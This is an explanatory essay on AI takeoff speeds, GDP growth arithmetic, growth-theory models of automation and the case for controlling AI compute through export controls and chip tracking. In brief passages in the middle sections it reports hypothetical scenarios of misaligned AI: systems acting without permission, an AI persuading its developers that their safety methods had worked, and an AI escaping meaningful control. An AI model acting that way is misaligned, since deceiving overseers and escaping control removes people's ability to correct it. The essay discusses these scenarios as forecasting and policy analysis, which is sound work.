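# Intermediate AI takeoff speeds and the case for controlling compute

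## What takeoff speed and compute control mean

*AI takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having a limited economic effect to transforming the economy, and *takeoff speed* is how quickly that happens. *Compute* means the chips and data centers that train and run AI, or the amount of calculation they perform. *Compute governance* means controlling chips, chipmaking equipment or data centers to influence who develops and runs AI, and how. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and part of the argument over those restrictions is about how AI will affect economic growth, and how soon.

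Takeoff speed can refer to the technology or to its effects. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, separates capabilities takeoff speed (how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence) from impact takeoff speed (how quickly AI's effect on the world grows). A fast takeoff in capabilities makes a fast takeoff in impact more likely but does not guarantee one. AI might pass human ability within a year while regulation and safety concerns keep it out of most workplaces for decades. Impact could also take off faster than capabilities if firms adopt more advanced systems with less delay than earlier ones. Davidson thinks impact takeoff speed is probably more important and harder to forecast.

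A *timeline* is how long it will be until takeoff begins or AI reaches some stated ability. It is separate from both speeds, so a fast takeoff could still be forty years away.

### Growth rates and compounding

Economists usually measure economic impact by gross domestic product (GDP), which the IMF's *Measuring GDP* defines as the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. "Growth" here means growth in real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for price changes. GDP omits some production, such as bread that a baker makes for the family rather than for sale. Davidson also warns that economic signs of AI progress, such as GDP growth, may appear only long after developers have built systems with dangerous abilities.

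A forecast that AI will "raise growth by 3 percent" is ambiguous. If growth is 2% a year, the forecast could mean a rise of 3 percentage points, to 5%, or a 3 percent increase in the growth rate, to 2.06%. *Additional growth* is always measured in percentage points, and means the points AI adds to annual GDP growth compared with what would have happened without it.

It is fairly easy to guess how the US economy would have grown without AI. The economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Total output has grown somewhat faster because the population also grew. Davidson puts the world economy's recent growth rate at about 3% a year.

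Small differences in these rates lead to large differences in the size of the economy because growth compounds. Each year's increase is a percentage of a total that already includes earlier increases. An economy of size Y that grows at a rate g for T years ends at Y × (1 + g)^T. It doubles when (1 + g)^T = 2, so the doubling time is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Since ln 2 is about 0.7, and ln(1 + g) is close to g for small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives the approximate doubling time. eCampusOntario's *The Rule of 70*, an open textbook chapter, uses this shortcut to get 35 years at 2% and 14 years at 5%. The table uses the exact formula because the shortcut fails at high rates. At 100% a year, for example, it gives 0.7 years, but the economy takes one year to double.

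| Annual growth | Doubling time (years) | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 19% | 4 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

By convention, growth of 30% a year or more is *explosive*. *Intermediate takeoff* ranges from about 1 percentage point of additional growth up to that threshold. At the bottom of the range, an economy that used to double in 35 years doubles in 23, and at the top it doubles in under three. Under one well-known definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. The table includes rows for 19% and 100% because those are the annual growth rates that produce these doubling times.

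The middle rows would be strange by historical standards. Davidson calculated past doubling times from David Roodman's data set on world output. Output took 223 years to double at the average pace of 1500 to 1820, and 19 years at the pace of 2000 to 2019. The fastest stretch in the series, 1962 to 1977, had a doubling time of 15 years, so even 5% world growth, if sustained, would be slightly faster than anything on record.

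The same arithmetic shows how long a faster-growing economy takes to pull ahead of a slower one. Suppose two economies start at the same size and one grows at 2% a year. The other would become twice as large in 24 years if it grew at 5%, in a little over seven years at 12%, and in just under three at 30%. These figures assume that the slower economy keeps growing at 2% and doesn't adopt the technology that made the other one fast, which may be fair over three years but is unrealistic over 24.

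### Why compute is easier to control than the other inputs

Developers make an AI model from data, algorithms and compute. *Training* is the long calculation that produces the model, and *inference* is running it afterwards. Both happen mostly on specialized chips in large data centers. Because the chips differ in speed, the research group Epoch AI counts them in "H100-equivalents", after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of simple operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's number, so a Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3. In January 2026 the world total passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and those chips drew over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses.

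Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They rate compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration, and rate none of the other inputs (data, algorithms and skilled people) high on any of these.

Large-scale AI compute is hard to hide because the installations are so big. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 17 times as many as two years earlier, and enough power for about 1.5 million American homes. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a determined government could put data centers underground or inside other industrial sites. Satellite images of a data center also don't show what its machines are computing.

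Economists call a good *excludable* if others can be kept from using it. AI chips are excludable because anyone who wants to use one must own it or rent time on it, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. A chip that one user occupies is also unavailable to others. Information is harder to restrict, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A trained model is also information, because its *weights*, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are a file. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that favors strong limits on AI development. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. He concludes that although training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips,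 a cluster of only a few can run it once it exists, and that a government that deleted a dangerous model might have no way to prove to other governments that no copy survived. Most proposals therefore focus on controlling training.

Compute is also easier to count than research talent, which has no accepted unit, because chips are discrete and have published specifications. Outsiders can estimate some of the total without any legal powers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) describes estimates built from earnings reports, company disclosures and analyst coverage. But Epoch's figures for Chinese compute leave out smuggled chips, which would be the hardest to control.

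The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on a few firms, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows. Each chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data, in a step called packaging. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Epoch AI found that in 2025 four American chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic, which suggests that packaging and memory limited the number of AI chips that year.

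Controls on compute become less effective over time because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given level of ability requires. The estimates that Barnett collects range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year. At the low end, a training run that occupies 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 of the same chips in four years. At the high end, it would need fewer than 30 in two years, and counting large data centers would then be of little use. For this reason, many analysts work with *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A government can control chips much more easily than algorithmic efficiency.

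### Where governments can apply control

The concentrated supply chain offers several places to intervene, and a government can use any of them alone or together:

- Finished AI chips. Export controls (government limits on selling to named countries or buyers) usually define a restricted chip by its performance. A stricter version would follow every chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled facility.
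- High-bandwidth memory. A chip without it is not much use for frontier AI, and only three major suppliers exist. US export controls have already closed most of the Chinese market to them.
- Chipmaking equipment, above all EUV machines. Controls here aim at a country's ability to make its own chips, so they take longer to bite.
- Cloud access. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and a foreign developer who cannot buy chips may be able to rent them as well. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so rules that made cloud providers identify their customers would need to reach only a handful of firms to cover most of the market.
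- Reporting or licensing of large training runs. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made developers notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A licensing rule would go further and require permission first.

Export controls do less on their own than this list might suggest, because they depend on enforcement abilities they don't provide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that someone must be able to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot chips that pass through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips.

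### What the control is for

People favor controlling compute for different reasons. Many want an advantage over a rival, in practice an American one over China. Others want to slow the development of dangerous AI systems, or at least supervise it, whoever the developer is.

A commenter who works on chip export policy makes the case for rival advantage in a reply to David Manheim's *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter writes that the goal has always been a structural lead, not stopping every chip. If the United States keeps ten times China's compute, it can run ten times as many AI agents even if the two countries' models are equally good. Leaks hurt this plan only in proportion to their size. For example, smuggling that added a fifth to China's stock would cut the ratio from 10:1 to about 8:1.

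Slowing or supervising development is more demanding. The regime Barnett describes would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold, gather all sizable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes the threshold easier to get around. It would bind every country, including the one that proposed it, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. A hidden stock of chips big enough for one large unmonitored training run could defeat the regime, even if it were a tiny share of the world total.

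The two programs could use many of the same tools, such as a registry of chips. They still conflict in some places, since export controls aimed at a rival leave the leader's own companies free to go as fast as they can. Manheim also worries that if takeoff comes soon, global cooperation against loss of control will be the most important safeguard, and that fights over hardware make such cooperation less likely.

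Davidson expects a faster takeoff to leave less time for AI progress to spread around the world, which raises the chance that one actor gains a decisive lead. He also expects it to leave less time for clear evidence of danger to appear and for researchers to act on it. If he is right, a faster takeoff strengthens the case for controlling compute. But controls take years to work. One reply to Manheim estimates that a policy change in 2025 would begin to affect Chinese AI models in about 2027 if it covered chips, and around 2030 if it covered chipmaking equipment. A fast takeoff that began soon could be over before the tighter rules had any effect.

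Manheim's original post argued that if takeoff is fast and near, it is too late for policy to change where the chips are. If AI adds only 1 to 5 percentage points to annual growth, he argued, the technology will spread everywhere long before the difference in growth gives anyone a decisive advantage, so what matters is who uses AI well, whoever owns the chips. He later conceded that export controls on chips would probably matter, but he did not say the same of policies on where to produce them. Even after that concession, it remains an open question whether the case for controlling compute depends on how fast AI raises growth. The answer may differ between a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival and one that wants nobody to train a dangerous system.

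## Whether takeoff is fast, slow or a range of rates

People who argue about takeoff often mean different things by the same words. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online catalogue, lists about a dozen meanings, and two of them account for much of the confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by elapsed time, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined it by economic output.

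### Two definitions of "slow"

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) measures takeoff from when a machine reaches roughly human-level intelligence to when machine intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would give governments time to react and developers time to test each system before building a stronger one. In a fast takeoff, the outcome would depend almost entirely on the project where it happened.

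Bostrom expected a fast or moderate takeoff. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his argument as an equation, in which the rate at which intelligence improves equals "optimization power" (the effort put into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). Human-level AI would attract money and talent, and would later supply much of the effort itself. Progress would accelerate if the difficulty didn't rise to match.

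Under the test Christiano proposed in a 2018 essay, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. He expects a slow takeoff. He argues that people can usually build a worse version of a technology before the best one, and that a worse version of extremely powerful AI would still be useful enough to transform the economy.

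A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19% a year, though the rate can vary, as in successive years of 5%, 10%, 25% and 40%. No rich economy has sustained such average growth in peacetime. The world economy's fastest doubling took 15 years, so a "slow" takeoff would be about four times as fast.

Christiano's test is about warning, meaning whether very fast growth comes before even faster growth. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same ratio to estimates of world output that reach back into prehistory. It finds only two cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, which is less certain because records are sparse, fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. By this standard the Industrial Revolution was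 slow, and a fast AI takeoff would be the first fast takeoff in about 5,000 years.

The test has no category for an economy that speeds up a great deal but never doubles in a year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses "no takeoff" for the view that growth will never reach a very high level, perhaps 30% in one year. An economy growing at 15% a year would quadruple in a decade and still count as "no takeoff". Most of the intermediate range would count the same way.

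"Slow" has also been used in a third sense, to mean that no single project pulls far ahead of the others. The economist Robin Hanson took the slow side in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected one AI system to improve itself until the rest of the world could not control it. Yet Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months.

### How speed, timing and impact come apart

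*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a slow takeoff may well arrive sooner than a fast one, though its author long assumed the opposite. If useful AI appears many years before human-level AI, it has those years to speed up research. Davidson quantifies this in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post that draws lessons from his report. In his model, if the difficulty of building human-level AI is held fixed, takeoff ends three years later for every two years cut from its length.

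Suppose a six-year takeoff would run from 2035 to 2041, and a four-year takeoff from 2040 to 2044. The slower takeoff would begin five years earlier and end three years earlier.

Forecasters who expect AI soon nevertheless tend to expect a fast takeoff too. If human-level AI is easy to build, that leaves less room for a long gap between the first economically important systems and the fully capable ones. Davidson's trade-off applies only when people agree on how hard human-level AI is to build, and they mostly disagree about that.

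Capabilities and impact can also take off at different speeds. Davidson measures capabilities takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably hand the task to AI after less than a year of engineering and reorganization. He guesses that this takes about three years. If the AI is aligned (does what people intend), he expects firms to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%. He expects adoption to be slower because new technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, workers and organizations will resist replacement, and people will be wary of handing over important decisions.

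The delay could also end abruptly. An AI company might keep its best systems for its own research as long as they were helping it build better ones, then release very capable AI all at once. If the AI is misaligned, Davidson expects impact to take off faster than capabilities, because at some point the systems would start acting without permission. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes a case in which businesses quickly adopt each modest improvement, which could transform the economy even though capabilities rise gradually.

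### The case against GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people worried about AI should watch for the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, rather than economic growth. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, but each might result from different AI abilities and after a different delay. Anyone who expects them to arrive together therefore needs to explain why.

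Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come before AI speeds up the whole economy. For that speedup, AI must become cheaper than the workers it replaces. Firms must also design and test new products, build factories, and compete with established companies that have already paid for their own. Gaining political power might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. A misaligned AI might only need to persuade its developers that their safety methods had worked. Output could also lag if rival superpowers keep their best AI off the market.

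His precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Someone watching world output would have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post objected that growth of 0.14% a year was already high by the standards of the time. Kokotajlo replied that the decisive change had come before 1700. He compared this to US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with observers recognizing a new era only at the end of the second doubling. European expansion is a suggestive precedent, but it took centuries, and Kokotajlo himself warns against relying on it heavily.

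His two hypothetical scenarios are more useful, because they show how Christiano's test can give the wrong answer. In one, profitable AI takes years to spread. Everyone can see research accelerating, several projects are near the frontier, and small accidents have alarmed the public. World economic growth is still 3% when extremely powerful AI arrives, and then it jumps to 300% with no period of 30% growth in between. Under the test, this counts as a fast takeoff, even though people had years of warning.

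In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI soon escapes meaningful control but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, so this takeoff counts as slow, even though people have almost no time to prepare. Kokotajlo would rather judge speed by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning and whether many projects share the lead, though these are harder to measure than GDP.

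Regulation could hold growth down even if firms wanted to use AI everywhere. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep powerful AI out of fields such as housing and medicine. If the law confined AI to a tenth of the economy, and output there grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 2%, total growth would start at 4.8%. That figure would reveal little about what the technology could do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a more extreme prediction by Yudkowsky, that growth will stay at 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds.

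In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano reasoned that AI would shorten product development enough for firms to deploy a system and speed up the economy with it in the months or years before a substantially better one existed.

Competition may also weaken regulation. A country that kept AI out of construction while its neighbor grew at 20% a year would face great pressure to change its laws. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes regulation among nine objections to the idea that AI could speed up growth about tenfold. How far regulation would limit growth depends on how many countries regulate and for how long.

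Kokotajlo makes a good case that GDP is an unreliable warning sign. He is less convincing when he says the point of no return will probably come first, because listing ways this could happen doesn't show how likely any of them is.

A government worried about a rival has a further reason to care about growth, because a country that grows faster for long enough can outspend its competitors on armies, research and more chips. Manheim discussed this kind of advantage in *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, where he considered a durable economic lead for the West over China. Kokotajlo's criticism is mostly about world output, which can stay on trend while one country's share of it rises. National growth rates would show that shift, but they would not show an advantage from AI that a government kept inside its military or a company kept inside its laboratory.

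### A ladder of additional growth

The size of the increase in growth matters more for questions about relative economic power than whether it is called fast or slow. Forecasts differ enormously. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, with others who think world growth could exceed 30% a year.

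The table assumes the economy would grow 2% a year without AI. The last column shows how long it would take to reach the same size at that rate.

| Additional growth (points) | Total growth | Output after ten years (start = 100) | Compared with no AI | Years needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1% | 123 | 1% larger | 10.5 |
| 1 | 3% | 134 | 10% larger | 15 |
| 5 | 7% | 197 | 61% larger | 34 |
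| 10 | 12% | 311 | 2.5 times as large | 57 |
| 28 | 30% | 1,379 | 11 times as large | 132 |

The bottom rung is close to Acemoglu's view. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* converts the midpoint of his estimates, a total gain of 1.25% over ten years, to 0.12 percentage points a year. Economists would struggle to separate an effect that small from everything else that moves GDP. The paper also converts another forecast, a 7% gain over ten years, to 0.68 points a year, which is a little below the second rung.

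If AI adds 1 percentage point to annual growth, a decade brings five extra years of ordinary growth. Governments would collect noticeably more tax, but the economy would still look familiar. If it adds 5 points, the upper end of Manheim's gradual case, output nearly doubles in ten years. Poorer countries have grown this fast by adopting technology that richer ones already had, but a rich country would have to do it with technology that was new to everyone.

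If annual growth rises by 10 points, from 2% to 12%, ten years bring as much growth as 57 did before, roughly the time from 1969 to today. A rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 2% would end the ten years with about 40% of the leader's output. If growth rises by 28 points, to 30%, ten years bring as much growth as 132 did before, roughly the time since the 1890s. Output would be almost 14 times as large, though not in every category, because people can't multiply land or hours in the day. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade.

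Christiano's "slow" takeoff, at 17 percentage points of additional growth, falls between the top two rungs. Debating only his slow and fast takeoffs therefore leaves out most of the ladder, including every rate that might give a government decades to respond.

### Whether an economy can stay on the middle rungs

The ladder of growth rates could still mislead. If AI's effect on growth reinforces itself, growth might stay near its old rate until the feedback became strong enough, then rise past 30% within a few years. The important difference between economies would be whether their feedback had reached that strength, and the middle rates would be ones an economy passed through as its growth accelerated.

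A recent growth model supports this view. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026), AI does some of the work in every sector, including research, and the extra output pays for more chips to run more AI. The paper behind it, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derives the condition under which these feedback loops overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With the researchers' chosen values, automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating 13% would make growth explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating. If the automated share rose by 2 percentage points a year, it would go from 8% to 13% in two and a half years.

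But an economy that crosses the threshold won't necessarily grow by 30% the next year. Davidson and colleagues say that an economy close to the threshold might take many decades to reach runaway growth. In a rough calculation with all software research automated and a little automation elsewhere, reaching it took less than six years. Both economies are explosive by their definition, but they would present governments with very different problems.

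The time spent in the middle depends on how quickly the growth rate itself rises. If the rate doubles every year, the tenfold increase from 3% to 30% takes 3.3 years. If the rate rises by a tenth every year, from 3% to 3.3% and then 3.63%, the same increase takes 24 years. Growth accelerates without limit in both cases, so accelerating growth can still leave a long middle period.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats acceleration as a matter of degree for a similar reason. It focuses on how much the next generation of AI improves for each unit of improvement in the current one. If each unit produces half a unit in the next generation, a quarter in the one after, and so on, the total gain is twice the original improvement. If each unit produces nine-tenths of a unit, the total is ten times the original, and if it produces a full unit or more, the total has no limit.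 Outcomes below this threshold of one still differ widely. A shortage of human labor, compute or data could also weaken the loop after it had started.

Bostrom placed the threshold at the "crossover", the point where an AI does most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an organization can be from that point. If Google made its search 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement would save 0.05% of their time. The feedback would become strong only if Google's products helped with almost everything its employees did. This suggests that AI will approach the crossover gradually as it takes on more research tasks, though AI now does far more of the work at AI companies than search ever did at Google.

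Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a physical reason to doubt the most extreme version of the threshold, in which AI capability reaches infinity at a definite date once the feedback is strong enough. This happens in many models, but Ord shows that it can't happen unless the *generation time* (how long one generation of AI takes to produce the next) shrinks toward zero, however large each improvement is. He also finds kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity, which the usual equation leaves out. He expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time. Separately, he notes that AI capability may have an upper limit, in which case the curve would eventually flatten into an S.

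Ord's argument is about what AI can do, while the ladder is about economic output, and a threshold in one need not produce a threshold in the other. AI research could speed up abruptly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy took Davidson's ten years to use the results. Growth might then spend most of that decade on the middle rungs, even though capabilities had passed through their middle range in a year or two.

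Whether growth could stay there for longer depends largely on bottlenecks. The 13% figure comes from a model in which more output from automated tasks can always make up for slow growth in the tasks that only people can do. Davidson and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic. If human tasks hold back the rest, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and the feedback weakens over time. They find that growth could still become explosive, but only if AI took over new tasks fast enough to overcome the bottlenecks.

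## What growth theory says about middle rates

In economists' models, incomes keep rising over the long run because people find new ideas, which let the same labor and equipment produce more. AI could add to growth by doing some of this research or by taking over tasks in ordinary production. Research by AI can speed up further research, and growth accelerates if this feedback is strong enough. Automating a fixed set of ordinary tasks raises output by a limited amount, and the effect on annual growth depends on how long the automation takes.

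### The research equation

A common equation for research is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of their work overlaps. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ / A^β.

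If research effort stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. Growth in the number of human researchers has prevented this slowdown. When research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If λ/β is one-third, research effort must grow by 6% a year to keep technology growing by 2%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to sustain steady progress.

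Now suppose AI does all the research on AI, and A is the efficiency of its algorithms. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant only if the two are exactly equal. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 15% if λ is 0.2 above β, and cuts it by about 13% if λ is 0.2 below.

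When λ is larger, A becomes infinite at a definite date, but growth can stay at middle rates for a long time first. With a gap of 0.2 and growth that starts at 10% a year, A reaches infinity after 50 years, and growth takes 33 years to climb from 10% to 30%. With a gap of 1, A reaches infinity after ten years, and the same climb takes less than seven. Ord showed that real AI can't reach infinity unless the time between generations shrinks to zero, so the equation describes the early years better than the last ones.

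Growth also depends on whether AI comes to need less compute to run or only becomes more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in efficiency to population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. If models become more capable but no more efficient, the number of AI researchers stays fixed and growth eventually fades, just as it would with a fixed number of people. Growth also fades if AI becomes more efficient but takes over the remaining human tasks too slowly.

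### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, uses public data to estimate whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. It estimates λ/β by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works if both rates have been steady. By one estimate, efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff at the leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also grown about threefold a year, so the paper puts λ/β at about 1.

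The loop also requires better algorithms to make AI more capable, and more capable AI to add to research effort. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale built from many benchmarks. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, the loop sustains itself when each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%, because 1/6.5 is about 0.15.

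The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is very likely an overestimate, according to the paper, but even a fourfold gain would average only about 9% per point over the whole period. The gain per point has probably been rising.

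The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The threefold figure covers only the first stage of training, while estimates for the whole development process range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort tripled, λ/β would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, so a gain of 9% would be enough.

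*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. Better choices get more progress from the same experimental compute, an effect the calculation leaves out. At the recent pace, the improvement in AI's choices was worth a doubling of that compute for every 4.6 ECI points, or about 15% a point, though it counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to experiments AI directs. An earlier set of parameters for the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, had assumed a doubling about every 8 points. When the researchers used their own estimate instead, the chance that better choices alone would make progress keep speeding up rose from 51% to 88%. The 88% figure assumes that the recent pace continues.

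Even if AI research speeds itself up, economic growth might not speed up too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI may improve fastest at work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and more slowly at messier work. The acceleration could also be temporary. If AI improves one part of a training process and the rest stays the same, the rest soon accounts for most of the cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already gets 50% of the possible performance from a chip can only get twice as fast.

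### Why weak links limit the gain

Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the same kind of bottleneck, which he calls a *weak link*, holds back the whole economy. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

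How much weak links matter depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarce ones limit total output.

If σ is 0.5 and AI does for free the tasks that make up half of all costs, output at most doubles. The arithmetic for this value of σ is the same as for average speed on a journey. If a driver covers half the distance instantly and the other half at the old speed, the trip takes half as long, so the average speed doubles.

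Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If AI makes tasks with a share s of total costs free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table shows it applied to several shares and elasticities. Jones and Tonetti estimate that software accounts for about 2% of GDP and cognitive labor for about a third.

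| Tasks that become free (share of costs) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.005 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive labor (33%) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all tasks (50%) | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

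The choice of σ matters at least as much as the share of tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives that result if σ is about 0.2. If σ were 0.75, replacing the same half would make output eight times as large.

There is decent evidence that σ is below 1. Information technology's share of US GDP has stayed between about 2% and 3% since 1985, according to a chart from Jones (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, even though the price of computing collapsed. If computing could easily replace other things, buyers would have shifted their spending toward it. The exact value of σ is much less certain. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and test values from 0.1 to 0.5. They also cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for a related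 quantity, the elasticity between capital and labor. These figures all come from past technologies, which replaced people at particular tasks, and a machine that could do almost any task might be a better substitute.

The formula also assumes that people who lose their tasks add nothing to the remaining ones. If they all moved to the remaining half of tasks and did them as well as the people already there, each of those tasks would get twice the labor, and output in the example would quadruple instead of doubling. The true gain would depend on factors such as whether programmers can become electricians.

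### How the pace of automation sets the growth rate

The formula gives the total gain in output but not how long it takes. If AI doubles output over three years, it adds about 26% growth a year. Over ten years it adds about 7%, over twenty about 3.5%, and over forty about 1.7%. The same technology could therefore produce slow, moderate or very fast growth, depending on how long the gain takes. Growth returns to its old rate once the change is complete, unless AI goes on to take over more tasks.

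In the model in Jones's 2025 slides, machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year, and the displaced workers move to the tasks that are left. The same number of people work on fewer and fewer tasks, so the labor available for each one keeps rising. Income per person eventually grows at θ/(1−σ) a year.

According to Jones and Tonetti, θ has averaged about 1.7% a year in American business since 1950. The table uses their σ of 0.3 to show how much faster automation would have to be to reach each rung of the ladder.

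| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Years for human tasks to halve | Growth from automation | Additional growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (historical) | 41 | 2.4% | 0 |
| 2.4% | 29 | 3.4% | 1 |
| 5.2% | 13 | 7.4% | 5 |
| 8.7% | 8 | 12.4% | 10 |
| 21.3% | 3.3 | 30.4% | 28 |

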